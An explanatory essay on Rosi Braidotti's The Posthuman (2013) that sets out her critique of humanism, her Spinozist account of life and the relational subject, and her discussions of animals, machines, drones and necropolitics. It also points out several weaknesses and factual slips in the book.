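# Rosi Braidotti's The Posthuman (2013): Argument, Structure and Reception

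## What is The Posthuman about, and why does Braidotti reject humanism?

In *The Posthuman* (2013), the philosopher Rosi Braidotti asks what should replace the European tradition's picture of the human being as rational, self-governing "Man". Braidotti thinks this picture has lost its authority, partly because feminists, anti-colonial writers and French philosophers attacked it, and partly because biotechnology, computing and a global market have changed the living world. She welcomes the loss and tries to work out who or what can think, act and answer for its actions once "Man" is gone, which she calls the question of the "subject".

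Braidotti is an Italian-born feminist philosopher who studied in Canberra and then in Paris. In *Posthuman, All Too Human* (2017), her Tanner Lectures at Yale, she recalls working in Paris with Michel Foucault, Luce Irigaray and Gilles Deleuze. She became the founding professor of women's studies at Utrecht University in 1988 and gave her valedictory lecture there in June 2022.

### The word before 2013

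Transhumanists, who want to enhance human beings through technology, had been using "posthuman" for possible future beings. Bostrom (2003), in a set of questions and answers for the World Transhumanist Association, defines posthumans as beings whose basic capacities would exceed ours so far that they would no longer be "unambiguously human by our current standards". They might be artificial intelligences, uploaded minds, or people who had accumulated enough changes to brain and body. Some might give up their bodies and live as patterns of information on computer networks. Bostrom presents transhumanism as an extension of humanism. He complains that some authors write as though we could become posthuman "simply by changing our self-conception", which he calls a confusion or corruption of the term's original meaning. This complaint could almost be a reply to Braidotti's book, which was published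 ten years later.

Braidotti closes her introduction by urging that "we need to learn to think differently about ourselves" (p. 12). Her disagreement with Bostrom is partly verbal, since he uses "posthuman" for future capacities and she uses it for a condition people already live in. But they also disagree about the individual. Bostrom puts a high value on the autonomous individual who plans and improves his own life, which is roughly the model of the human that Braidotti wants to abandon.

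Literary critics used the term differently. Ihab Hassan had written of humanism turning into something "we must helplessly call post-humanism", and Katherine Hayles used the passage as the epigraph to the first chapter of *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). Hayles began with a scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a robot surgeon strips away a brain layer by layer, reads off the information and transfers it to a computer, where the patient wakes with the same mind as before. It struck her as a nightmare. She set out the assumptions that make such a story believable: that the pattern of information matters more than the material carrying it; that consciousness is a late and minor product of evolution; that the body is only the first prosthesis we learn to use; and, most important for her, that human beings and intelligent machines can join seamlessly.

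Hayles described this outlook but objected to its neglect of the body. She saw the "liberal humanist subject" giving way, which she defined, following the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, as a person who owns himself and owes society nothing for what he is. She hoped for a version of the posthuman that would accept human finitude and dependence on the material world. Braidotti is far closer to this than to Bostrom, although she reached her position through the political movements of the 1960s and French philosophy, while Hayles reached hers through the history of cybernetics.

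### Four questions

Braidotti asks her four questions on page 3 and then tells four short stories, which she calls vignettes, mostly from the news. Each vignette leads into a chapter.

| Question (p. 3) | Vignette (pp. 6–10) | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| What is the posthuman, and which intellectual and historical routes lead to it? | A Finnish student shoots eight people dead at his school in 2007, after posting a video of himself in a T-shirt reading "Humanity is overrated" | 1. Post-Humanism: Life beyond the Self |
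| Where does the posthuman condition leave humanity, and what new kinds of subject does it support? | People in Afghanistan eat grass to survive while European farmers feed meat to cows, the practice behind "mad cow disease" | 2. Post-Anthropocentrism: Life beyond the Species |
| How does the posthuman produce its own inhumanity, and how might we resist it? | An American drone and French jets bomb Muammar Gaddafi's convoy before Libyan rebels kill him | 3. The Inhuman: Life beyond Death |
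| What happens to the humanities, and what is theory for? | A cognitive scientist attacks the humanities at a Dutch academy meeting | 4. Posthuman Humanities: Life beyond Theory |

Braidotti tells the Finnish story so that readers don't mistake an attack on the idea of Man for contempt for people. She insists that philosophical anti-humanism has nothing to do with "cynical and nihilistic misanthropy" (p. 6). She says that when Nietzsche proclaimed the death of God and of the Man built upon him, he meant only that nobody could any longer treat human nature as stable, universal and self-evident.

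### "Man" as a norm

Chapter 1 starts from Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of the Vitruvian Man. For Braidotti, it sums up the humanist belief in bodily perfection, matching mental and moral values, and an almost boundless human capacity to improve through reason (p. 13). She uses "humanism" to mean the tradition that made this figure the standard for what is human. Philosophers later extended this ideal from the individual to Europe. In her account, Hegel, and then Edmund Husserl in the 1930s, treated Europe as the home of reason, and as a quality of mind more than a place (pp. 14–15). Braidotti acknowledges that Husserl was defending reason against the threat of fascism, but she objects that even this defence made one region's history the standard for everyone.

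Braidotti's central claim is that the human of humanism is a norm, which institutions use to sort people, rather than an ideal or "an objective statistical average or middle ground" (p. 26). An average would describe the members of the species and would change if they did. Her denial that the human of humanism is an ideal is odd, since she has called him one from the first line of the chapter. Presumably she means that he has never worked as a mere aspiration. The Vitruvian figure is male, white, European, handsome and able-bodied, and what he has in common with most members of the species is, she remarks, "a very good question indeed" (p. 24). Humanists generalized this one way of being human into *the* human, so everybody else counts as a deviation from it.

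To be "different from" the norm "came to mean to be 'less than'" it (p. 28). Braidotti (p. 27) counts three kinds of "other": women, set apart by their sex; native peoples, set apart by race; and the natural world, from animals to the planet itself. Each served to confirm Man's superior position. The people ranked lower lost their standing and often their lives, as "disposable bodies" (p. 15). The ranking also damaged European knowledge, an idea Braidotti borrows from the sociologist Paul Gilroy. Europeans who placed other peoples outside full humanity produced half-truths about them, which built ignorance into learning that was meant to be universal (p. 28).

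Braidotti does not think a norm is bad in itself. She calls the humanist norm "just highly regulatory" (p. 26), and hence useful to people who want to exclude others. Her argument therefore depends heavily on the historical record, but she offers few cases of her own. She relies on other writers' summaries, above all Tony Davies's sentence "All Humanisms, until now, have been imperial" (p. 15). A reader who suspects that empires used humanist language mainly as decoration will find little here to change their mind. Right after quoting Davies, she does add that people have also committed atrocities out of hatred for humanity, and refers back to the Finnish killer.

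### Anti-humanism and its dead end

Braidotti says she is "none too fond of Humanism" (p. 16). Her generation grew up with anti-humanism, the rejection of Man by French philosophers, feminists and anti-colonial movements from the 1960s on. Anti-humanists argued that individualism, which liberals took for a fact of human nature, belongs to a particular culture and period (p. 24). They also criticized Marxists. Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir had already linked the triumph of reason to the power of dominant groups, but they still trusted a universal reason to put things right (p. 20). Braidotti reads Foucault's announcement of the "death of Man" in *The Order of Things* as an attack on the humanism that remained in Marxism, which still had a single, masculine subject driving history forward (p. 23).

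Feminists then applied the same criticism to their own movement. De Beauvoir had made Woman the measure of all things female and so created a bond between each woman and all the others (p. 21). Later feminists replied that nobody can speak in one voice for women, natives or any other marginal group (p. 27).

Braidotti thinks the anti-humanists were right about Man, but she admits that they could not live up to their own position. They "often end up espousing humanist ideals", she writes, "freedom being my favourite one" (p. 29). Her main example is emancipation. Liberals drew autonomy, responsibility and self-determination from the humanist tradition, and radicals drew solidarity, social justice and equality. Anyone who protests against the exclusion of women or colonized peoples is using some of these ideals. She also reports an argument from the followers of Jacques Derrida that declaring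 humanism finished assumes human beings can end a tradition by deciding to, which is itself a humanist belief (p. 30).

Braidotti also questions the humanist link between emancipation and secularism. The separation of church and state pushed faith into private life, where European society had already placed women. Drawing on the historian Joan Scott, she points out that the French revolutionaries who separated the two showed no sign of making women's equality a priority (p. 34). She is willing to believe that religious piety can support political agency, though she notes that this idea would have distressed de Beauvoir (p. 35). Populist politicians in Europe have also begun to use the emancipation of women, gays and lesbians for xenophobic purposes, praising it as the mark of Western superiority (p. 36).

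Braidotti argues that anti-humanists reach a dead end, because being "simply secular" would mean siding with Western supremacists, while rejecting the Enlightenment would contradict the aims of any critical project (p. 36). Her point about the Enlightenment is convincing because it rests on commitments that critics of exclusion already hold. Her claim about secularism seems too quick. A secular feminist who hears a politician use women's rights against Muslims can say that he is misusing them, and it is hard to see why her secularism alone would make her his accomplice. Braidotti is probably describing a debate that had become politically awkward and rather tired, more than a real dead end.

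Braidotti proposes post-humanism as a way past the argument over whether Man deserves defending. She wants to look instead at the models of the self that other people have been developing in the meantime. She points to the movements for women's rights and the environment, and against racism, colonial rule and nuclear weapons. Conservatives blame these movements for the crisis of Man, but Braidotti sees in them people whom the old norm ranked as lesser producing "fully fledged alternative models of the human subject" (pp. 37–38).

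### Three kinds of posthuman thought

Braidotti is not alone in this territory, and from page 38 she sorts the other occupants into "reactive", "analytic" and "critical".

The reactive thinker is the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, a slightly strange choice because, by Braidotti's own account, Nussbaum denies that European humanism is in crisis. She is included because she responds to the same pressures. Nussbaum sees that a global, technology-driven economy fragments societies and encourages relativism, and her remedy is universal humanist values centred on respect for human dignity. She also hopes these values will counter nationalism and American ignorance of the rest of the world. Braidotti welcomes Nussbaum's concern with the subject but objects that this subject is again the liberal individual with a fixed identity. She finds Nussbaum "paradoxically parochial" (p. 39) because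 Nussbaum ignores where her universal values come from and who is speaking for them.

The analytic strand comes from science and technology studies, the field that examines how scientists and engineers work and how their products alter social life. Sarah Franklin, Celia Lury and Jackie Stacey write of "panhumanity", a worldwide sense of connection among people and between people and their surroundings. Braidotti accepts the description but adds that much of this connection is shared fear, and that living closer together has not made people more tolerant (p. 40). She also includes the sociologist Nikolas Rose, who studies the new forms of community and citizenship that people build around their biology, and the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who attributes a moral role to technological devices.

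She admires this research but thinks it is limited by its "high degree of political neutrality" (p. 42). Rose, like Franklin and her colleagues, aims to understand closely how new technologies function in practice, and Braidotti objects that this aim leaves the inequalities they produce without a sustained political analysis. She attributes this gap to the absence of subjectivity, which is "out of the picture" (p. 42). She reasons that questions about values, belonging and government all presuppose somebody who holds the values, belongs or governs, and that without such a subject the questions are divided among separate disciplines. She finds the opposite fault in political theorists such as Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who write with great sophistication about subjectivity but tend to avoid science and technology (p. 43).

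This is plausible as a description of how academic fields divide their labour, but less fair as a charge against Rose. One page earlier, Braidotti praised him for defending "a vision of the subject as a relational process", but objected that he brings back a Kantian notion of moral responsibility and with it the individual (p. 41). So Rose does have an account of the subject; she thinks it is the wrong one, or that he has two that don't fit together. They disagree about what subjects are like, and she can't settle that by saying that his field left the topic out.

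Braidotti calls her own position critical posthumanism. It draws on French post-structuralism, the feminists who distrusted universal claims, and the anti-colonial thought of Frantz Fanon and his teacher Aimé Césaire. She adds Edward Said, Paul Gilroy and the ecological feminists Maria Mies and Vandana Shiva (pp. 46–49). The subject she wants to build from them is made of its relations to others, human and non-human. It is divided within itself, yet "still grounded and accountable" (p. 49). She insists on accountability because she doesn't want to trade individualism for relativism. She also wants these subjects to form an "affirmative bond" (p. 50), rather than come together only because the same disasters threaten them all, though at this stage she says little about what would hold that bond together.

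### Can anyone separate the good humanism from the bad?

Much of the case for going beyond humanism, rather than reforming it, depends on a short passage on page 30, where Braidotti says she finds it "impossible, both intellectually and ethically" to detach humanism's positive elements from their problematic counterparts. She gives three examples: individualism breeds egotism, self-determination can turn into arrogance and domination, and science has dogmatic tendencies. These claims differ in strength. If self-determination *can* turn into domination, then sometimes it does not, and a person could reasonably keep self-determination and guard against domination. The examples don't show that the good and the bad have to come together.

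The writers she relies on do not seem to believe it either. Braidotti says Fanon "wanted to rescue Humanism from its European perpetuators" because he thought they had betrayed and misused it (p. 24). Gilroy calls colonialism and fascism a betrayal of the Enlightenment ideal, which he means to defend (p. 47). A charge of betrayal makes sense only if the ideal differs from the conduct. Said is the most direct, arguing in a passage she quotes that a critic can attack humanism "in the name of Humanism" and make a different kind out of it, one that is cosmopolitan and has learned from the experience of empire (p. 47). Even Mies and Shiva, who oppose Western humanism outright, hold what she describes as a "non-Western neo-humanism", with universal needs that range from food and shelter to dignity and joy (p. 49).

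Gilroy's case includes a reason that should trouble Braidotti more than it does. She reports that race theorists, like feminists, are suspicious of taking apart a subject-position "which historically they never gained the right to" (p. 47). People whom Europeans never counted as full human subjects may feel that this subject is being abandoned just as they are about to be counted as one.

Braidotti has a possible answer in the chapter's conclusion, where she says that there are "many Humanisms" and that she has struggled with essentially one line of them (p. 50). Her objection might then not apply to Said's humanism. But on the next page she calls overcoming "this notion" a historical, ethical and political necessity, without limiting the claim to that one line. Inseparability could also mean that whoever takes over these ideals takes over their record too, and has to answer for it. That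 reading would fit her insistence that Europeans hold themselves accountable for their past, and Fanon, Said and Gilroy could all agree with it, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to leave humanism behind.

Braidotti seems to know that the matter is open. She concedes that "my relation to Humanism remains unresolved" (p. 25) and wonders whether some residue of humanism is inevitable (p. 36). In the introduction she lists her own ideals, including social justice, academic freedom and respect for human decency, and calls them "perfectly compatible with the best humanist values" (p. 11). That phrase separates the best humanist values from the rest, which she later finds impossible to do. The summary of the book on her website goes further and describes her as outlining "new forms of cosmopolitan neo-humanism".

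In her Yale lectures four years later, Braidotti describes critics of humanism as both pressing the Enlightenment to fulfill its promises and producing other notions of the human. Her examples go back to 1791, when Olympe de Gouges wrote a declaration of the rights of woman and Toussaint L'Ouverture's revolution began, in which he tried to apply the universal principles of equality to slaves in the French colonies. Both were holding the French revolutionaries to principles already announced. If they count as forerunners of these critics, then Braidotti rejects only part of humanism, namely the single European standard called Man and the ideal of the self-sufficient individual that came with it.

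## How does the book get from living matter and capitalism to a new idea of the subject?

Having rejected Man, Braidotti needs to say what a subject could be made of. She begins her second chapter (pp. 55–104) with her favourite sentence in English, in which George Eliot imagines hearing "the grass grow and the squirrel's heart beat" and dying of the roar. For Braidotti, the roar is the energy running through everything, which people mostly ignore. Eliot also translated Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher from whom Braidotti takes monism. This is the view that there is one kind of matter and no basic split between mind and body or nature and culture.

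### Five steps from Spinoza to the subject

Braidotti doesn't write in proofs, and she circles back a good deal, but her reasoning comes down to this:

1. There is one kind of matter (p. 56). Descartes separated mind from body. Spinoza denied the separation, which makes human beings a part of nature with no special place above it.
2. Matter organizes itself. Braidotti credits molecular biology with this discovery and uses the word "autopoietic", or self-making (p. 59). Matter can do this, she says, because informational codes drive it and because it interacts with its surroundings (p. 60).
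3. All species share this capacity. She calls it *zoe*, life as a force running through all of them, as against *bios*, the life traditionally reserved for humans (p. 60).
4. Zoe has value wherever it occurs. **This is where an ethical premise enters.** The earlier steps describe the world. With "zoe-centred egalitarianism" (p. 60) Braidotti adds a view about how to treat it, and she later speaks of an ethics that "values zoe in itself" (p. 95).
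5. The subject is a set of relations. Self-organization doesn't stop at the edge of the human individual, so neither does the self, which takes in ties to animals, the earth and machines (pp. 60, 82, 92).

Monism had a poor political reputation because Hegel and the Marxists who followed him explained historical change by conflict between opposites, which had no place in Spinoza's philosophy. From the 1960s on, French philosophers including Louis Althusser and Gilles Deleuze saw this as an advantage, because they wanted to think about difference without arranging it in opposed pairs (p. 56). Their approach would appeal to Braidotti, who thinks humanists used such pairs to rank people.

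The second step is shakier than Braidotti makes it sound. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed autopoiesis in the early 1970s to explain what makes the simplest living thing alive. Ramos Mejía, Jacky Rosell and Penchansky (2024) explain in *Reflexiones en torno a los usos del concepto de autopoiesis* that a living thing produces the boundary that marks it off, and the boundary in turn makes it a unit that can go on producing itself. This is a theory of life, and molecular biologists have not shown it to be true of matter in general. Braidotti moves between "matter" and "living matter" as if the difference were unimportant.

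Maturana and Varela's organism is also an odd model for a relational self. It takes in food and reacts to disturbances, but nothing outside it helps to organize it. Ramos Mejía and colleagues find that Braidotti adds a kind of organization shared between a body and its surroundings. They wonder whether anything is left of the original concept after a similar revision by the French psychoanalyst Félix Guattari.

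### A market that already ignores species

Braidotti thinks the market stopped putting the human species at the centre before philosophers did. She calls the present economy "advanced capitalism" and says that it profits from living matter and from information about it. Its raw materials include genes, stem cells, seeds and bacteria, as well as personal data. She describes data banks of genetic, neural and media information about individuals as "the true capital today", and gives Facebook as a more banal example (p. 61).

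Following the sociologist Patricia Clough, Braidotti argues that once bodies count as stores of information, traders can compare the value of any form of life with that of any other (p. 62), so a human cell line and a strain of bacteria become the same sort of asset. In her introduction, she illustrates the point more bluntly with newspaper figures showing that each cow in Japan received US$2,555 in subsidy when national income per head in Ethiopia was US$120 (p. 8).

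Braidotti calls this capitalism post-anthropocentric, because it no longer places humans above other life, but "not necessarily or automatically post-humanistic" (p. 65). It still sells to the old humanist individual, who now expresses himself by choosing among products. She includes a picture of a Starbucks cup with the Vitruvian Man on it and suggests the motto "I shop therefore I am!" (p. 63). She also denies that blurring categories has made people equal, writing that the economy no longer classifies people by skin colour and "remains nonetheless profoundly racist" (p. 98).

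Her alternative to all this is "non-profit" experiments with what technologically altered bodies can do (p. 61). These are meant to be collective and to change how people live with others (p. 92), whereas companies turn the results of their experiments into property to be sold. She gives few examples. The closest she comes is sexuality, where she wants people to find out what bodies can do outside the pairing of male and female (p. 99). In an essay on new fields in the humanities, Braidotti (2019) writes of "community-driven, non-profit experiments with minor knowledges", which suggests that communities might carry them out.

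"Non-profit" is still too broad to distinguish Braidotti's experiments, since an army laboratory makes no profit either. If the market already treats species alike, ignoring the distinctions between species can't be what makes her experiments better, so the difference must come from the value she gives to zoe in step 4.

### Becoming-animal: Dolly and the oncomouse

Braidotti divides the new relations into becoming-animal, becoming-earth and becoming-machine. The division persists in her later thought, which Susen (2022), in *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, discusses under "zoe-, geo-, and techno-based dimensions". Braidotti uses "becoming", a term from Deleuze and Guattari, for a relation that alters both sides, so that neither can be described properly without the other (p. 79). It does not involve imitating an animal or a machine.

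Braidotti starts her discussion of animals with a joke classification by Borges, which divides them into those we watch television with, those we eat and those we are scared of (p. 68). People have also used animals as moral emblems, such as the noble eagle and the deceitful fox. She wants animals, including those made in laboratories, to be taken literally, as creatures with their own ways of living.

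Braidotti calls Dolly the sheep her "icon of the posthuman condition" (p. 74). Because Dolly came from a cell instead of a mating, Braidotti concludes that the sheep was "delinked from reproduction and hence divorced from descent", a copy without a single original, both orphan and mother of herself. Braidotti sees a pathetic irony in this futuristic animal's death from rheumatism.

Dolly did not die of arthritis. Vets found it in 2001 and treated it successfully, according to the University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly*. They put her down in February 2003 after a scan showed tumours. She had caught a virus that causes lung cancer in sheep, as had other sheep at the Roslin Institute. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that made her, denied any link with the arthritis, The Irish Times reported in *Dolly the cloned sheep is dead*.

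The mistake about the disease matters little, since lung cancer from an infected flock is just as ordinary a death. The claims about descent matter more. Dolly had an original, a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe whose udder supplied the cell. She also had six lambs with a Welsh Mountain ram called David, so "delinked from reproduction" can describe only her own origin. A weaker version of Braidotti's point still holds, because one breed supplied Dolly's DNA and another supplied the egg and the surrogate, and the word "mother" doesn't describe that arrangement very well.

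The oncomouse fits her argument better. Researchers engineered it for cancer research, and it was the first animal to be patented, so it is a living mammal, an invention and property. Donna Haraway, the feminist theorist of science on whom Braidotti relies here, calls the mouse her sister and a Christ-like figure that suffers so that women may survive breast cancer (p. 75). Braidotti claims kinship with it too. She says that as a woman she is "structurally serviceable", closer to the organisms that supply cells and organs than to any ideal of the inviolable human being (p. 80). This kinship comes from a shared position in an economy that uses both their bodies, and it doesn't require the mouse to resemble a person.

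### Against extending humanism to animals and the earth

This is why she rejects animal rights. Her opponents include the philosophers Peter Singer, Martha Nussbaum and Mary Midgley, and the primatologist Frans de Waal. She admires de Waal's work on empathy among apes and calls it extremely relevant to her own theory (p. 78). But she thinks all four practise "compensatory humanism", in which people who have damaged the other animals make up for it by offering them human privileges.

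Braidotti has two objections to extending the human category to animals (p. 79). Doing so confirms that the human is the category that counts. It also loses sight of what is particular to each animal, because it treats every creature as an example of the same universal value, empathy.

These objections work best against arguments from likeness, such as the claim that apes deserve moral consideration because they show something like human morality. They are weaker against Singer, whom Braidotti describes as defending the "moral rationalism of animals" (pp. 76–77). His best-known argument rests on the capacity to suffer, and a hen doesn't need reason or human-style morality to suffer. A right would also give the hen some protection now. Braidotti would leave the middle ground between humans and animals "normatively neutral" so that new ways of relating can emerge, though she also insists that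 people remain accountable for the well-being of engineered animals (p. 80).

Becoming-earth widens the focus from other species to the planet. Braidotti draws on the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, who argues that climate change has made human beings a geological force and that historians must now consider a future without people (p. 83). She shares his unease about who "we" are in such statements, given how much carbon emissions differ between rich and poor countries (p. 88). A subject centred on the earth would have to take these inequalities into account. She recommends the method of "de-familiarization", a deliberate loosening of the habits and identities through which people see themselves as the centre of things (pp. 88–89).

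Deep ecologists, such as the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, also cite Spinoza and treat everything as connected. Braidotti objects that they set nature against technology, which brings back the division that monism was supposed to remove, and that they end up humanizing the environment (pp. 84–86). The essay *Transversalising the Ecological Turn* recounts a story of Naess's that shows what she means. He was studying acid under a microscope when a flea jumped into it, and he said its struggle would have left him indifferent if he had seen nothing in it resembling himself. Naess wanted people to expand the self until it included the flea, whereas Guattari, like Braidotti after him, wanted to loosen the self.

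Braidotti is less fair to the Gaia hypothesis, which she groups with deep ecology as treating the earth as "a single, sacred organism" (p. 84). Clarke reports in *Margulis, Autopoiesis, Gaia* that Lynn Margulis, who developed the hypothesis with James Lovelock, did not think Gaia was an organism. She described it as a property that emerges from interactions among organisms, the planet and the sun. Braidotti could have used Margulis's version, which also fits with autopoiesis.

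### Becoming-machine

People once thought of machines as imitations of human abilities. Braidotti thinks electronic technology has made the relation between humans and machines more intimate, because it connects directly with bodies and nervous systems and changes them (pp. 89–90). Cyborgs, beings that combine organism and machine, are therefore already common. She counts fighter pilots and athletes among them, as well as the badly paid workers who keep the digital economy going.

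Braidotti draws philosophical support from Guattari. Varela had distinguished autopoietic systems, which produce themselves, from allopoietic ones, which produce something else, as a car plant produces cars. He reserved "autopoietic" for living things. Braidotti says Guattari extends the term to machines, and the result is "a radical redefinition of machines as both intelligent and generative" (p. 94). In this account, machines develop through generations, relate to one another as well as to people, and carry possibilities that nobody has yet realized.

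Braidotti leaves out a condition of Guattari's claim. In *Chaosmosis* (1995), he accepts that technical machines look allopoietic by themselves, but says they become autopoietic when one considers them within the "assemblages" they form with human beings (pp. 39–40 of his book). A welding robot doesn't make or repair itself, but an industry made up of robots, engineers, mechanics and designs renews itself and replaces old models with new ones. Guattari adds that such an assemblage lasts only if its human labour and intelligence are renewed as well. He says that his question about a machine is "not about its vital autonomy – it's not an animal" (p. 34).

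With the condition restored, the argument is more modest, and I think most readers would find it more believable. It supports Braidotti's view that people and their devices form units that neither could form alone, but it gives her no reason to call the device intelligent on its own.

Braidotti accepts intimacy with machines but rejects "the trans-humanist fantasy of escape from the finite materiality of the enfleshed self" (p. 91). As a monist, she does not believe in a separate mind that could leave the body behind. She wants to keep an equal distance from that fantasy and from liberal individualism (p. 102). Her charge of escapism fits transhumanists who hope to upload their minds to computers, but many others would be content with a healthier body and a longer life, though her criticism of individualism still applies to them.

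### Is technology neutral?

Braidotti had already discussed autonomous machines in her first chapter (pp. 43–45), drawing on *Robot ethics* (2012), a leading article in The Economist on whether robots can make moral decisions. Its examples included a drone that might fire on a house sheltering civilians and a driverless car that could avoid pedestrians only by endangering its passengers. Braidotti reports that such machines will make life-or-death decisions "and thus assume agency" (p. 44). The article's wording was more cautious: "thus assuming—or at least appearing to assume—moral agency". Braidotti leaves out both the doubt and the word "moral", although she goes on to call it an open question whether autonomous machines can make moral decisions.

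The article made three recommendations. First, lawmakers should settle whether the designer, programmer, manufacturer or operator is at fault when something goes wrong, and machines should keep logs that explain their decisions. Second, robots' judgements should seem right to most people. Third, engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers should work together. The Economist warned that the need for logs might rule out neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following set rules. Braidotti paraphrases this as a preference for rule-following systems over "decision-making systems" (p. 45), which obscures the worry that people might be unable to trace why a learning system acted as it did.

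Braidotti takes the article as a sign that even a cautious business magazine no longer assumes a human individual is in charge, and that it prefers "pragmatic experimentation" to humanist values (p. 45). This is a generous reading, because the magazine was not proposing a new kind of subject. All four candidates for blame are people or firms, and the experiments are studies of how people respond to moral dilemmas.

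Braidotti holds that technology is "normatively neutral" (p. 44). She is arguing against Peter-Paul Verbeek, the Dutch philosopher she places in the analytic strand of posthuman thought, who she says moves moral intention from human consciousness into artefacts (p. 42). Verbeek (2013), in *Technology design as experimental ethics*, instead calls technologies "morally charged" because moral decisions take shape between people and things. An ultrasound scan, for instance, helps determine what an unborn child is for its parents, and so affects their decisions. Braidotti also calls his approach "profoundly humanist" (p. 41), yet the second chapter of Verbeek's *Moralizing Technology*, the book she is discussing, is titled "A Nonhumanist Ethics of Technology".

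Whether neutral technology can also be intelligent and self-organizing depends on what "neutral" means. If a neutral device leaves its user's values and choices untouched, Braidotti can't call technology neutral. She says that all technologies have "a strong bio-political effect" on the bodies they come into contact with (p. 90), and a machine that forms part of the subject can hardly leave the subject unchanged.

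But she seems to mean that machines have no moral aims of their own. She says they lack "intrinsic humanistic agency" (p. 45), and she later calls the relations that form subjects "normatively neutral" too (p. 92), apparently because nobody should fix their moral outcome in advance. In this sense there is no contradiction, since a machine could process information and adapt to its surroundings without being a guide to right and wrong, just as a bacterium organizes itself without having morals.

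One drawback of this reading is that Braidotti has much less to dispute with Verbeek, who doesn't claim that a scanner has moral aims when nobody is using it. Both place moral action in combinations of people and things. Another drawback is that the moral standing of machines remains unclear. A thing can lack moral aims and still deserve consideration, as a mouse does, and Braidotti wants people to feel responsible for "techno-others" (p. 103), but she never says plainly whether a machine has zoe. The "newly patented creatures" she mentions on the same page seem closer to living things such as Dolly the cloned sheep than to machines such as drones.

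### Why she keeps a subject

Braidotti spreads much of the self over other species, the planet and technology, but she refuses to follow theorists who drop the subject altogether. "One needs at least some subject position", she writes, and although it need not be a single being or exclusively human, it "must be the site for political and ethical accountability" (p. 102). It must also be a place for shared hopes, because people who want a different future need some sense of who wants it. If critics give up on the subject, the market's version of it, the individual consumer, will remain.

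Accountability is the hardest thing to derive from Braidotti's model. She describes the self as the effect of encounters and desires "which one is not in charge of" (p. 100), and people usually excuse each other for what they could not control. A court can fine a manufacturer, but it is hard to see how it would divide a penalty among a programmer, a satellite and a drone. When Braidotti wants conduct to change, she asks "the dominant party, in this case anthropos himself", for a little goodwill (p. 88). Only the human members of the new subject seem to be accountable, even though it may also include the oncomouse.

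## What does the book say about killing, death and the humanities?

In her third chapter (pp. 105–142), Braidotti discusses the cruelty that accompanies the technologies she has described, and how people might think about dying. She takes two meanings of "inhuman" from the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard. The first is what capitalism does to people when it manages them for efficiency. The second is a part of each person that reason and will do not control, which helps people resist such treatment (pp. 108–109). Later in the chapter, she identifies this inner "inhuman" with death.

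### From managing life to deciding who dies

Foucault used "bio-power" to mean the way modern governments manage the life of populations. Braidotti thinks his successors use the word too freely by also applying it to wars and epidemics. She asks, "What does life (bios) have to do with it, though?" (p. 115).

Braidotti particularly dislikes a reading of Foucault's late work that makes citizens responsible for their own health. She associates this reading with Nikolas Rose and others, and argues that it makes illness look like the patient's fault when governments are cutting public health services. Her examples are campaigns against smoking, drinking and obesity (p. 116). She prefers Foucault's earlier work on how power shapes the people it governs.

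Braidotti moves from there to death by drawing on Patricia Clough, who describes how institutions sort populations by genetic risk. Foucault had called ranking populations by their chances of survival racism, and Braidotti says that genes have replaced skin colour as the basis for the ranking (p. 118). Deciding which people to keep healthy also means deciding, in effect, which to let die. She mentions debates over access to HIV drugs and malaria vaccines (p. 117).

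The political theorist Achille Mbembe uses the term "necro-politics" for power exercised by deciding who dies and how. In the wars he describes, militias, security firms and regional warlords claim the same right to kill as state armies. They destroy roads, power lines and hospitals, and the survivors end up in camps (p. 123). Braidotti extends the idea to the planet and to the detention of refugees in Europe.

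The term is broad by this point. Braidotti's "ways of dying" include poverty, eating disorders and burn-out as well as massacre (pp. 111–114), and in many of these cases nobody decided that anyone should die. She quotes Dipesh Chakrabarty making the same distinction between nuclear war, which would be a conscious decision, and climate change, which is an unintended consequence (p. 111).

She also responds to the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who wrote about power over death before Mbembe. Agamben calls people "bare life" when a sovereign has stripped them of all protection and can have them killed. Braidotti objects that he equates zoe with this helplessness, whereas she uses the word for a force that keeps producing new life. She also thinks he encourages gloom about politics and technology by viewing all life against the background of mortality (pp. 120–121). She admires Hannah Arendt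 more, because Arendt answered totalitarianism by insisting on human rights for all.

Agamben and Braidotti mostly differ in subject, since he describes what a state can do to a prisoner and she describes what living matter goes on doing anyway. Both descriptions could be true of the same man in the same camp. A few pages later, she reports without objection the view that refugees are the perfect example of Agamben's disposable humanity (p. 127). She objects instead to making a prisoner's helplessness the starting point for a philosophy of life.

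### Gaddafi's convoy and the military robots

Braidotti's best-known example is the drone attack on Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi's convoy shortly before rebels killed him (pp. 8–9). The American Predator drone had flown from Sicily, and an operator near Las Vegas controlled it by satellite. Braidotti asks whether such an operator is still a "pilot", and how he differs from the airmen who bombed Hiroshima. She returns to the episode in chapter 3 because it combines efficient unmanned weapons with "dismembered and humiliated human bodies" (p. 122).

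Braidotti dates Gaddafi's death to 10 October 2011, but it was 20 October, according to The Aviationist's *The Air Strike That Led To The Capture (And Subsequent Killing)* (2021). Her complaint about "the denial of the role played by" drones in his death (p. 9) is a more serious problem. American officials told reporters about the strike at the time, as the news reports in the Atlantic Council's *US Predator attacked Gaddafi convoy also targeted by French jet* show. "Neglect" would have been fairer than "denial". One official could not confirm that Gaddafi was in any of the vehicles. Braidotti could have used this, since it suggests that the drone operator may not have known whom he was shooting at.

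Braidotti's longer survey of military robots (pp. 124–127) takes its figures from press reports of 2012, mainly in The Economist and The Guardian. The Sand Flea can jump onto a roof nine metres high, and a Dutch surveillance drone called DelFly weighs less than a gold wedding ring. The Avenger drone carries up to 2.7 tonnes of bombs and equipment. CIA drones struck Pakistan three times in 2005 and 76 times "last year", which in The Economist meant 2011. Braidotti adds that one of the 76 strikes was crucial to killing Gaddafi, but those strikes were in Pakistan and he died in Libya.

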